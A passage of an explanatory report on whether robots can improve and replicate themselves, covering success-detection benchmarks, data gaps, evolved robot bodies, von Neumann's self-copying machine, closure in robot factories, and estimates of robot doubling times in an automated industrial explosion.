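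The results from FailBench fit his argument. The detectors were fairly reliable when success depended on which object had moved, but their accuracy was close to chance when it depended on whether two parts had made contact. If a model cannot detect from a video whether a plug is fully in its socket, a robot will have difficulty learning the last millimetre of the movement from videos alone. Bai and colleagues add that text contains almost no measurements of touch, so a language model cannot get the missing information from its training text.

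Recent robots have nonetheless done delicate work with very little touch sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots used only cameras for Holson's household challenges. The robots in ENPIRE have no artificial skin, but their agents can read the turning force in the gripper's motor, which Xiao and colleagues found crucial for noticing when an object slips. Other systems have learned to lace shoes and insert USB plugs.

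These results show that robots can do some precise tasks without humanlike touch. But Brooks was writing about general dexterity, and each of these robots trained on the task it performed. A robot can learn what a good insertion looks like by practising with one plug, but if it had to insert an unfamiliar plug behind a cupboard, where its cameras see nothing, it would need another way to find the socket.

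### The data gap

Robots have far less data to learn from than large language models do. To quantify the gap, Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who co-wrote the ENPIRE and ASPIRE papers, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model.

The comparison gives a sense of the gap's size, but not of how much data robots need. If a year of robot work were as useful for training as a year of reading, 20,000 robots working day and night would close the gap in five years. It could take much longer, since robots learn little from repeating what they already do well. It could also take less time, because a vision-language-action model starts with what it has learned from images and text.

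One way to close the gap is to collect more data. Luo and colleagues describe SOP, a system that sends the experience of a whole fleet of robots, along with human corrections, to a central computer that trains a shared policy. Its developers report that performance rose almost in proportion to the number of robots. If this holds for larger fleets, robots already at work could supply much of the missing data. But people still correct the robots, so a larger fleet may also need more people. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, is instead collecting videos of people and says it has 37.5 million. Brooks's objection applies directly to these videos, since they do not record pressure.

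Another way is to need less data. GPT-6 Astra can control a simulated robot by using camera images to choose where the hands should go next. According to Bai and colleagues, it succeeded in 22.5 per cent of 2,100 trials on 42 tasks, far more than two other language models. That is too low for practical use, but remarkable for a model not trained on those tasks. In a separate test, the EmbodiedEvo system let a coding agent practise on one scene of each task and write down what it had learned. Its success on new scenes rose from 8.5 to 30.2 per cent. The agent had to reason through every attempt, at an average cost of $5.73.

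Bai and colleagues show that a coding agent can also do the reasoning in advance. Their agent wrote programs that then ran without any language model and succeeded in 148 of 150 simulated attempts. The approach worked for only four of the seven tasks they tried. On the hardest, the programs completed 78 to 95 of 100 attempts, but 3 to 16 ended in an emergency stop because of an unsafe movement. General models can therefore already replace some robot data, though the evidence comes mostly from simulators, where contact and friction are simpler than in a real kitchen.

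### What the companies say

In October 2026 the Chinese company Unitree announced a project called Rehearsal, in which humanoid robots are supposed to write their own code and simulations and so improve with ever less help from engineers. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* reports that people will still give feedback and assess the robots' performance. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, described what he expects "as AI models improve", and the article gives no test results. Rehearsal is therefore evidence of what a large manufacturer wants to build. The method is plausible, since Eureka, ENPIRE and ASPIRE each automate part of it.

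Wang also said that Unitree's robots could be cleaning rooms within a year, but Tesla's experience suggests some caution. According to the same article, Elon Musk has acknowledged that Optimus robots still struggle to complete varied tasks on their own, and that engineers are still working on their safety and reliability. This admission is more informative than most company statements about robots because Tesla has a strong interest in presenting Optimus favourably. It also fits the research results, in which success rates near 100 per cent come from one or a few tasks in a prepared setting.

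### No demonstration of recursive self-improvement

The surveys of October 2026 agree that nobody has demonstrated physical recursive self-improvement. Zhou and colleagues found no demonstration of it in any of the work they reviewed. Luo and colleagues found good evidence that robots can improve their skills, produce data and models that help later learners, and train with better procedures. In some systems, the part that makes the improvements also gains new knowledge or tools. But no physical study in their review isolates a gain from recursion.

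In a survey from the following month, Li and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues' conclusion without disputing it. This adds little independent support, because five people worked on both the survey and the review by Luo and colleagues. Li and colleagues raise the more basic concern that researchers often don't report what resources an improvement took, how much results varied between runs and how often the success check was wrong.

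Several newer systems have "recursive self-improvement" in their names, but the term usually means something weaker than the standard. Bai and colleagues, for instance, call their method Skill-RSI because an agent keeps revising the same robot program. They say that the agent, its tools and its way of diagnosing failures never change, and they leave improving these to future work.

A shortage of robots does not explain the missing evidence. Luo and colleagues estimate that one repetition of their two-round test needs four robots, and ENPIRE's fleet already has eight.

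## Can robots design and build new robots without people?

Software can design simple robots, and small robots can join ready-made modules into copies of themselves, but no robot has designed another robot and built it from raw materials. People still help assemble humanoid robots, whose makers usually buy the motors, bearings and chips from other companies.

### Searching for a body

A program can search for a robot's body by trial and error, in four steps:

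1. Variation: the program makes random changes to a set of candidate bodies, such as lengthening a bar or adding a motor.
2. Simulation: it tests each candidate in a physics simulator and scores it, for example by how far it moves.
3. Selection: it mostly keeps and varies the candidates with high scores.
4. Manufacture: after hundreds of rounds, somebody builds the best design.

The program usually varies the controller at the same time, since an extra leg is no use to a controller that cannot move it.

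Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, describe what they believed was the first system to connect such a search to a machine that made the robots' bodies automatically. Their robots consisted of bars, ball joints, motors that lengthened or shortened a bar, and artificial neurons that controlled the motors. They had no sensors, so they could move but not react to anything. A robot's score was the distance it travelled during 12 cycles of its neural network.

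The search began with 200 robots that had no bars or neurons. Typically, no robot moved for several tens of generations, because movement requires at least a working neural circuit attached to a motor. Most runs lasted 300 to 600 generations and included about 100,000 tests. Some of the successful robots were symmetrical, although the program didn't reward symmetry. Lipson and Pollack suggest that symmetrical robots move in straighter lines and therefore get further.

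The search also favoured simple robots, which nobody had intended. When 16 processors shared the work, simulations of simple robots finished sooner, so these robots produced offspring sooner than complicated ones did.

Another program turned three of the successful designs into solid models, and a 3D printer made each body in one piece, with the balls already inside their sockets. Printing took 12 to 22 hours.

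| Robot | Distance in simulation | Distance in reality, adjusted for the printed robot's smaller size |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm |

The arrow and the pusher fell short mainly because their limbs slipped on the floor, which the simulator's model of friction had not predicted. As a result, the tetrahedron travelled furthest in reality, although it had the lowest score of the three in simulation. The search could not correct this ranking error because it never received the printed robots' results.

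People chose the goal, designed the standard joints and motor mounts, and supplied the motors and the printer. They also snapped in the motors and told the simulator what the printer could make, which were the only human contributions Lipson and Pollack counted. They called the whole system a "primitive replicating robot", though the robots it printed could not design or print anything.

Later programs search much faster. In 2023 a team at Northwestern University replaced random changes with a simulator that calculates how each small change to the body would affect its walking. The program started with a shape that could not walk and designed a walking robot in under half a minute on a laptop. People then took far longer to make the robot, casting its body in silicone rubber and connecting it to an air supply that makes it walk by inflating and deflating it.

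Both searches considered only bodies made from very few kinds of materials and parts. Designing a humanoid's hand is harder because its motors, gears, sensors and wires must fit into a small space and survive months of use. A simulator that incorrectly predicts how a bar slides on carpet is unlikely to predict accurately how such a hand will wear.

### A robot that works out its own shape

A robot that changes its own body also needs to find out how the change affected it. In 2006, engineers at Cornell University demonstrated a four-legged robot that could work out its own shape. It had eight motorized joints, sensors for the angle of each joint, and two sensors for the tilt of its body.

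The robot began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then generated 15 models of the body that might explain the recording and looked for a movement for which the models' predictions differed most. For example, if one model had a leg at the front and another had it at the side, the program would choose a movement that should tip the body forwards in one case and sideways in the other. The robot made that movement, and the program used the result to improve the models.

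After 16 such movements, the program used the best model to work out a way of walking. The robot could then walk forwards without practice, though not exactly as far as the model predicted. Learning to walk by physical trial and error can take hundreds or thousands of attempts. The program ran about 250,000 simulations instead.

The engineers then removed part of one leg. The robot repeated the process, found that the leg was shorter, and devised a different way of walking. In 30 repetitions, choosing movements for which the models' predictions differed worked better than choosing movements at random, both before and after the damage.

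People had built the robot, written the simulator and set the goal of walking forwards. They had also limited the models to flat arrangements of eight limbs, and after the damage the program could change only the sizes of the limbs. The robot could therefore recognize a shorter leg but not an additional one. But a robot that improves its own body would need a similar model, because it has to predict how a new limb will behave before anyone makes it.

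### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

John von Neumann, whose remark about a "singularity" Ulam recorded, also worked out how a machine could copy itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes the simplest version of his idea. The machine has a memory tape with instructions and moves about in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, throws it back if it isn't the one it needs, and connects the right parts in order. When the new machine is complete, the old one copies its tape into it and switches it on.

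The machine therefore needs three working parts and a description. Let d(X) be a description of some machine X:

- The constructor, A, reads d(X) and builds X.
- The copier, B, reads d(X) and makes another d(X).
- The controller, C, runs A and then B, puts the new description into the new machine, and starts it.

Call the three working parts together M. If M receives a description of itself, then

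M + d(M) → M + d(M) and a second M + d(M)

The machine follows the description to build a new machine and also copies the description into it. Without that copy, the new machine would have a complete body but no instructions, so it could not reproduce. Copying the description without following it would produce only more tapes.

This double use also answers an old objection from sceptics, that a machine would need to contain a complete description of itself, including a description of the description, and so on for ever. d(M) describes only the working parts, and the copier duplicates it symbol by symbol without interpreting it, just as a photocopier can copy a manual in any language. NASA points out that living cells work in much the same way, interpreting DNA to make proteins and also copying it for the next generation.

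The design shows how robots could pass on a better body. If someone changes the description d(M) to d(M + G), where G is an improved gripper, the new machine will have the gripper and pass it on to its copies. If someone fitted the gripper to the old machine without changing the description, that machine's offspring would not have it. The design does not explain where better grippers would come from, and von Neumann did little work on whether a line of such machines could improve.

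John von Neumann proved that a machine could copy itself in an imaginary grid, where each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its neighbours. This refuted the claim that machines can only build machines simpler than themselves. But the proof did not deal with physical production, because only patterns of states move in the grid. His other version, in which a machine builds its copy from spare parts, assumes an endless supply of the right parts.

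### Closure and the lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, participants in the NASA study considered whether a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon could grow and eventually copy itself using only local materials and established ways of processing them. They used the word "closure" for a system's ability to supply itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs.

Closure depends on what counts as a part. The NASA team gave the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. "Reproduction" would be very simple for this robot, but only because someone else had built almost all of the new one. At the other extreme, a designer who tried to account for every atom would never finish.

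Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, divide closure into three kinds. A system has matter closure if it can process and shape everything it is made of, energy closure if it can power its own construction, and information closure if it can direct the work without outside instructions. They also describe three tests from the NASA study for the supply of parts: whether the system can make every kind of part, enough of each, and fast enough.

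Suppose a factory staffed by 1,000 robots has to build 1,000 more. Each robot has 30 joints, and each joint needs a reducer, a compact gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The factory therefore needs 30,000 reducers. If it cannot cut gears, it fails the first test. If its cutting tools wear out after 20,000 reducers and it cannot replace them, it fails the second. If it makes 30 reducers a day, it can finish only one robot a day, however quickly it makes everything else. If its robots last two years, it will then lose them faster than it builds them and fail the third test.

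The factory could add a machine to make new cutting tools, but some of that machine's parts may need another machine to make them. The NASA team proposed going through the list repeatedly, adding machines until no gaps remained, then removing any unnecessary ones. A rigorous check would require an inventory of every screw, washer and spring in the factory. NASA never built the factory, but its study concluded that complete closure was possible in principle and that partial closure might be more practical in the near term.

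Partial closure can still save a lot of transport. Freitas and Merkle cite studies of space manufacturing that concluded a system could supply 90 to 96 per cent of its own needs. Engineers sometimes call the rest "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that people must get from food. The following table shows how much a factory could build for each tonne it imports.

| Closure by mass | Imports for 100 tonnes of new equipment | New equipment per tonne imported |
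|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 tonnes | 1 tonne |
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 100 tonnes |

The figures of 90 to 96 per cent are for factories that make other products, so they may be too optimistic for a self-copying system.

Closure by mass is also a poor measure of independence. A factory that makes everything in a 35-kilogram robot except 100 grams of chips has 99.7 per cent closure, but it cannot produce a working robot without chips from outside.

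Chips are the obvious part to import because the equipment that makes them is so heavy compared with the product. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine may weigh about 35,000 times as much as the few ounces of chips it contains. A small factory that made its own chips would have to build, maintain and copy much more machinery.

### Robots that assemble robots from modules

Engineers have demonstrated self-copying in the laboratory by giving robots large, ready-made parts. In 2005 a Cornell team that included Lipson presented robots made of motorized cubes about ten centimetres wide. Each cube had two halves that could swivel against each other, and electromagnets connected it to its neighbours. A stack of four cubes bent over, picked up new cubes from fixed places and assembled another stack of four in about two and a half minutes. People kept restocking those places, and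 the table supplied the electricity. Every cube already contained a motor, magnets and a small computer with the program for copying.

*Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible system. Lipson, now at Columbia University, was again on the team. The system's only building block is the Truss Link, a bar that can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres and has a magnetic connector at each end. Each link contains motors, batteries and a small computer, and its materials cost more than $200. Wyder and colleagues use "metabolism" to mean that a robot grows by taking in material from its surroundings or from other robots. Under their rules, a robot may receive energy and robot parts from outside, but physical help only from robots made of the same parts.

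In the main experiment, six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined together. The combined robot crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about 66 per cent faster on a downward slope. Each step covered less ground but took 16 seconds instead of 36.

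A person controlled the robots with a keyboard in every physical experiment, either by sending commands to individual links or by starting short programs. The researchers also designed the slopes, the ledge and the obstacle that made the folding possible. Over 37 attempts to form the tetrahedron, they adjusted the course and the operator learned to steer. The sixth attempt after the last adjustment succeeded.

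Wyder and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations in which the links moved at random for 20 minutes. The robot that precedes the tetrahedron appeared in 44 per cent of them, but the tetrahedron never did. The researchers argue that it would have appeared if they had run more or longer simulations, since a person managed to form it on the physical course. They may be right, but a practised operator's success is weak evidence about links that move at random.

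In the experiment closest to reproduction, a finished robot helped build another. The robot stood on a raised platform and reached down through a slot with its walking stick. It lifted a loosely connected group of links by one corner until the others could shuffle into place and form a new tetrahedron. Once the researchers had settled on a setup, this worked in three of ten attempts. The new robot lacked a walking stick but could in principle pick one up.

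The researchers also demonstrated a simple repair. They made one link let go, as it is programmed to do when its battery runs low, and the robot replaced it with another. But a link needs its own motors to let go, so the robot could not shed a link with broken motors this way.

Both systems come close to closure only if a whole module counts as one part, because the robots make none of the motors, magnets, batteries or chips inside the modules. The experiments demonstrate assembly and, for the cubes, automatic copying of a simple structure. They offer almost no evidence that robots could make their own components.

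### Robot factories in 2026

For decades, the Japanese company Fanuc has used industrial robot arms to help make more robot arms. Some companies now promise that humanoids, or production lines with no people, will build humanoids.

People still do some of the work on China's first "fully automated" production line for humanoids, according to Xpert.Digital, an industry blog. The blog reports that the line started work in Foshan on 29 March 2026, with a capacity of 10,000 robots a year. Autonomous vehicles and other transport systems move things between the workstations, but engineers adjust the workstations by hand, workers wire the sensitive electronics, and people clamp each finished robot into a frame for testing. A blog is a weak source, but these details are specific, and they contradict the article's more exciting headlines.

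People, unsurprisingly, still do the wiring. Cables bend unpredictably, and a plug may look connected when it is not. Video-based success detectors judge this kind of contact badly.

The Chinese company UBTECH is one of the largest makers of humanoid robots. MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China, reports that earlier models of UBTECH's Walker robot have worked in factories owned by BYD, Geely and other carmakers, and at the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. UBTECH wants the Walker to reach 80 per cent of human productivity by 2027. MERICS says the company still has to improve the robot's dexterity, movement control and hands to reach that target. The target suggests that present robots are less than 80 per cent as productive as people, and that people would still be more productive if UBTECH succeeded.

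These reports show that Walkers have done factory work, but not that they build other Walkers. In March 2026, UBTECH also signed an agreement with the software division of the German company Siemens to help it expand production, according to Shenzhen Daily's *UBTECH, Siemens forge strategic partnership to scale robot production* (2026). UBTECH will contribute its robot technology and Siemens its experience with digital manufacturing. Some of the knowledge needed to make the robots therefore comes from outside, so the factory does not have information closure either.

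To check a claim that robots build robots, outsiders would need figures that a video of a humanoid on an assembly line doesn't show: how many steps the assembly involves, how many of those steps robots complete, how often a person has to intervene, and how many hours people spend on each finished robot. The last figure would be the most useful. If it is ten hours, a staff of 100 who each work 2,000 hours a year can build at most 20,000 robots a year, however many robots help them.

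### The parts of a humanoid

Even a production line without people would depend on many other factories. This table lists some of the main parts of a typical humanoid, with examples of companies that make them.

| Part | What it does | Examples of makers | What its production requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | Move the joints | Maxon (Switzerland), or the robot company itself | Copper wire, thin steel sheets, magnets, winding machines |
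| Reducers | Turn fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation | Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) | Special steel, precise gear cutting, heat treatment |
| Bearings | Let joints turn with little friction | SKF (Sweden), NSK (Japan) | Hardened steel and very fine grinding |
| Chips | Run the policy and control the motors | Nvidia (United States) designs them, TSMC (Taiwan) makes them | Pure silicon, clean rooms, lithography machines |
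| Batteries | Store energy | CATL (China), LG Energy Solution (South Korea) | Refined lithium and other materials, coating machines, dry rooms |
| Magnets | Produce the force in the motors | Mostly Chinese companies, such as JL Mag | Rare-earth mining, chemical separation, furnaces |

A robot company can bring some of this work in-house. It could wind its own motors, for example, but would still buy the wire, the steel and probably the magnets. Each time the company starts making a part itself, it replaces one purchase with several simpler ones, at least until it reaches raw materials.

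The supply chain is longest for chips. TSMC makes the most advanced ones with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, each of which has tens of thousands of parts from suppliers around the world. A humanoid that could assemble another humanoid would be no closer to making a lithography machine. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle counted both microelectronics and ball bearings among the likely vitamin parts.

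Automation and closure are therefore different achievements, and robots would need both to reproduce without people. A factory that assembles bought parts without any workers is fully automated but has almost no closure. By contrast, Freitas and Merkle describe how, nearly a century ago, Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit received iron ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and made almost every part of a car. But it needed a great many workers and produced cars rather than more factories.

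A self-replicating system does not necessarily have to be in one place. Freitas and Merkle quote an argument that all the factories in the United States, taken together, can clearly produce more factories, since they produced the existing ones. Critics had objected that this system includes people. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system that makes all its own equipment is self-replicating even if people operate it. This is a reasonable point about definitions, but it leaves open whether the system could work without those people.

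The argument does change what robots would have to achieve. The world economy already makes every part of a humanoid, along with the machines that make those parts. Robots would have to take over the jobs people do in existing mines, refineries, chip plants and gear works, including maintaining and repairing the machines, but they would not have to invent a compact factory that turns rock into robots. A humanoid that could wire electronics, adjust workstations and clamp robots into test frames would remove the need for people on the line in Foshan, but the line would still stop if nobody repaired the grinding machines at its bearing supplier.

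## How fast could the number of robots grow?

Annual robot production currently doubles about every three years, averaged over five kinds of robot. If machines did all the work, including mining and building factories, the stock of robots and factories could double in about one year, according to two estimates. Both estimates assume full automation, which nobody has achieved, and neither forecasts when it will arrive.

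### Production today

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), another study for Epoch AI, gives these figures:

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
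| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The humanoid trend is the fastest and the least reliable. It starts from a few hundred robots, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can do little useful work yet. If the trend continued, companies would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but Denain and Rivière call this figure much more speculative than their others.

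These figures describe yearly output, whereas the robot doubling time is how long the stock of robots and the machines that make them takes to double. According to Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, the last doubling of the world's robots took six years, based on a source that counts robots in factories. People did most of the work in that doubling, so it shows how fast industry can expand with human labour.

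### If demand suddenly jumped

If robots could do most manual work, buyers would want far more of them than factories could supply. To estimate how quickly production could respond, Denain and Rivière compared the yearly growth in output before and after the start of earlier emergencies.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
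| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold |

One estimate, based on the most comparable cases, is that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Production of four-legged robots would then double every five to eight months, and production of drones, arms and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months. The range is a matter of judgement, since the multiplier was much higher for synthetic rubber and slightly lower for attack drones. Some of these products also had the help of wartime governments, which could order whole industries to change what they made. But robots that could replace manual workers might attract more money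 than any of these products did.

With unlimited money, a company in China could probably open a new factory in six to nine months, while one in the West usually takes two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the industry would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 workers in total. At 2,000 hours a year per worker, that is 8 to 24 hours of work per robot. A shortage of assembly workers is therefore unlikely to hold production back, and robots that took over final assembly would not speed it up much.

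Parts are a more serious constraint, especially high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints. The humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids a year, or about 30 times 2025 production. At the present growth rate, humanoid makers would reach that limit in two and a half years, or sooner if other industries kept their share of the reducers.

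Suppliers can expand, though, since reducers don't need the clean rooms that chips do. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand jumped. If it jumped at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These estimates leave out robots helping to build robots, which they expect to matter only after companies have deployed many capable ones.

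### A bottleneck and how to remove it

Suppose a fixed supply of reducers limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year. Ignoring wear, a stock of 500,000 humanoids can double in one year, but a stock of 5 million takes ten. Extra robots can't speed up production, however well they work, because there are no extra reducers to build with. If each robot lasts five years, the stock can never exceed 2.5 million, because at that size 500,000 robots wear out every year.

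The limit disappears if the system increases its closure, the share of its own needs that it supplies. Suppose robots also run the gear works and build new gear-cutting machines, so that the supply of reducers grows in proportion to the number of robots. Ignoring wear, the two cases compare as follows:

| Years | Stock with a fixed supply of reducers | Stock if the supply grows with the robots |
|---|---|---|
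| 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 2 | 1.5 million | 2 million |
| 5 | 3 million | 16 million |
| 10 | 5.5 million | 512 million |

The growth in the exponential column would require other parts besides reducers. According to Denain and Rivière's parts list, torque sensors and precise joint-angle sensors would run short at 1.25 million humanoids a year, which that column would pass in the third year. Some of the screws that drive the limbs would run short at 1.5 million, and motors at about 4.5 million. At each shortage, either outside suppliers would have to expand quickly enough or the robots would have to take over another part of the supply chain.

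### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin before robots can do all physical work. In the first stage, AI directs human workers. For example, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them as they work and plan whole factories around what it learns.

They estimate a roughly tenfold increase in physical output from three sources. Better instructions could make workers about twice as productive, better management could make firms three times as productive, and people who leave office jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these give 12, which they round down to ten. They base the first two figures on evidence that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the best firms about three times as much. Multiplying those two figures may count some of the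 gain twice, since good firms probably have better workers.

On the discussion forum LessWrong, a reader of the Forethought paper objected that steel and chemical plants already run day and night, so better instructions could add little. The reader added that most of the world's workers are already manual workers, which makes it hard to double their number. Another reader thought the gain could exceed tenfold in poor countries, and one of the paper's authors agreed that the estimate might be too low for those countries. Whatever its size, the gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

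In the second stage, robots and other machines replace human labour and can together make all their own parts. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things faster than large ones can.

### The first doubling time

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. Both assume present-day machinery and plentiful AI to control it.

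The first method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value were new factories, doubling the original stock would take 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about two years. (If each new machine started work at once, compounding would shorten this to about 17 months.) Human labour accounts for roughly half of the costs, but automated factories could make up for this by running at night. The last step is a guess that better management by AI would make growth two to four times as fast, which would bring the doubling time to a year or less.

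The other method asks how soon a humanoid could pay for itself:

1. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is as good as the best workers might do six times as much, worth $240,000.
2. A humanoid costs about $100,000, so it pays for itself in five months.
3. That price includes only a small share of the cost of a factory that lasts ten years. If robots double every year, each year's robots must pay for new factories as well. Building these in weeks would be extremely expensive, if it were possible at all. This raises the doubling time to one or two years.
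4. AI replaces the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price, which might halve the doubling time again.

The result is again "on the order of a year" in the paper's main text, but the appendix ends with "a few years".

### The input-output estimate

Binder reaches a similar figure using official tables of purchases among about 400 American industries. To illustrate the calculation, suppose an economy makes only machines that make more machines. For each dollar of yearly output, it uses up 50 cents of its own products, needs 80 cents' worth of equipment, and loses 5 cents' worth of equipment to wear. That leaves 45 cents to invest, which expands the equipment by 45/80, or 56 per cent, a year. If new machines start work immediately, the economy doubles in about 15 months.

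With many industries, the same balance is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x is a list of each industry's output. Ax is what the industries use up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate g. John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest possible g, along with the mix of industries that achieves it.

Binder published the details in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on LessWrong. This table adds one complication at a time. It assumes that factories run day and night, with normal breaks for maintenance.

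| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months |
| Robots at $30,000 each, and the computers to run them | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel extraction that need twice as much equipment | 12 months |
| Delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries. He considers the figures for Britain and Ireland unreliable. In the other 16, the doubling time was between 1 and 1.8 years.

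A $30,000 robot that replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy takes much longer to double because robots are only a small part of what it has to build. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing is 1.4 per cent of output, while construction is about 20 per cent and machinery 17 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent and 1 per cent of the American economy now. Binder therefore expects the first doubling of the whole economy to take several years, although the automated part would grow faster from a tiny start.

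### Which assumption matters most?

| | Davidson and Hadshar | Binder |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour needed | None | None |
| Production methods | Present-day at first, improving later | Those of 2017, never improving |
| Effect of better AI management | Growth two to four times as fast | None |
| Price of a humanoid | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Share of output reinvested | All | All in the main estimate |
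| Raw materials | No lasting shortage | Mining becomes more expensive and oil runs short |
| Doubling time | About a year | About a year |

The two calculations are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and both calculations depend on how much American industry produces with its equipment.

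Full automation is the most important assumption, because neither estimate applies without it. Of the other assumptions, the share of output reinvested affects the speed most. In a reply on LessWrong, a Forethought author noted that people now consume about 80 per cent of output and reinvest 20 per cent. If that continued, the number of robots would take five times as long to double, or about five years. Binder calculates that reinvesting half would give a doubling time of 20 months. He expects competition to keep the share high, since a country that reinvests everything would soon outproduce one that reinvests half.

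The price of automation has a smaller but not negligible effect. If robots and chips cost ten times as much, the doubling time would rise from 11 months to 18, according to the tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder's article claims that they could cost that much without significantly slowing growth.

### Ore, energy and land

Some readers on LessWrong thought that raw materials would stop the growth much earlier. One argued that once robots make labour cheap, land, energy and materials become the expensive part of production. A Forethought author replied that the estimate already includes mining, because it is an estimate of how long the world's equipment would take to reproduce itself if it were used only to mine materials and build more equipment. This answers the objection if mining costs stay at today's level, but not if they rise as the best deposits run out.

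*The AI Industrial Explosion* examines this for each metal. Iron and aluminium are plentiful. Copper is harder. Miners already work ore that is only about 0.5 per cent copper, and an economy ten times as large would have to use ore of about 0.15 per cent. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, copper no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and also in motors if the motors can be about 1.3 times larger. Binder concludes that scarcer metals would slow the first few doublings only slightly, mainly because mining is about 1 per cent of output.

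Energy is more restrictive. Binder estimates that a fourfold increase in the economy's equipment would use up most of the world's oil. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* pointed out that coal and gas can be turned into oil, though burning them on this scale would badly damage the climate. Lemoine (2025) argues in *Energy and Growth* that only a manufactured energy source, such as solar panels, can sustain growth in the long run. Robots could make the panels if robots and energy were enough to make more robots.

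A solar-powered factory must also collect enough energy to make the panels for its copy. A reader of the Forethought paper cited research showing that panels take one to four years to produce the energy that went into them, and concluded that such a factory could not copy itself in less than a year. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* supports this conclusion for present technology. In its model of an economy that runs on solar electricity, the power industry would need about 1.6 years to produce the equivalent of its own inputs. The whole economy would take about 17 months to double, compared with seven months if it ran on fossil fuels.

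Today's solar panels are heavy because they have to last for decades. Binder calculates that light panels designed to last one year, together with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, could generate as much energy as it took to make them in about ten days. Even after allowing for factories and transport, there would be enough energy for a doubling every ten days to a month. The estimate depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. It shows only that energy need not be the limit, and Binder thinks that robots and chips, which have long supply chains, could take longer to reproduce.

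Land would limit how many times the number of robots could double. According to Binder's figures, the world now uses about 18 terawatts of power, and solar panels on all its land could supply about 6,000. Power use could therefore double a little over eight times before reaching that limit. If it doubled every year, solar panels would have to cover all land within nine years.

Davidson and Hadshar allow for more growth. They assume that robots could use 5 per cent of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or 10,000 terawatts. This would power 100 trillion humanoids at 100 watts each, about what a human body uses. Binder assumes 1,000 watts per robot, so his 6,000 terawatts would power 6 trillion robots, more than 700 for every person alive.

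Davidson and Hadshar also argue from the historical record, in which resource shortages have never capped economic growth. A reader replied that the economy has grown 10,000- to 100,000-fold in the past 10,000 years. On that record, it would be surprising if a shortage stopped growth within the next tenfold increase, but not within the next thousandfold increase.

### Construction time, permits and demand

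Even a perfect robot workforce would have to wait for concrete to set and machines to arrive. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that if buildings took an average of two years to become useful, the doubling time would rise from 11 to 17 months. Binder later estimated the delays for each industry separately and got a doubling time of about a year, close to his original 11 months.

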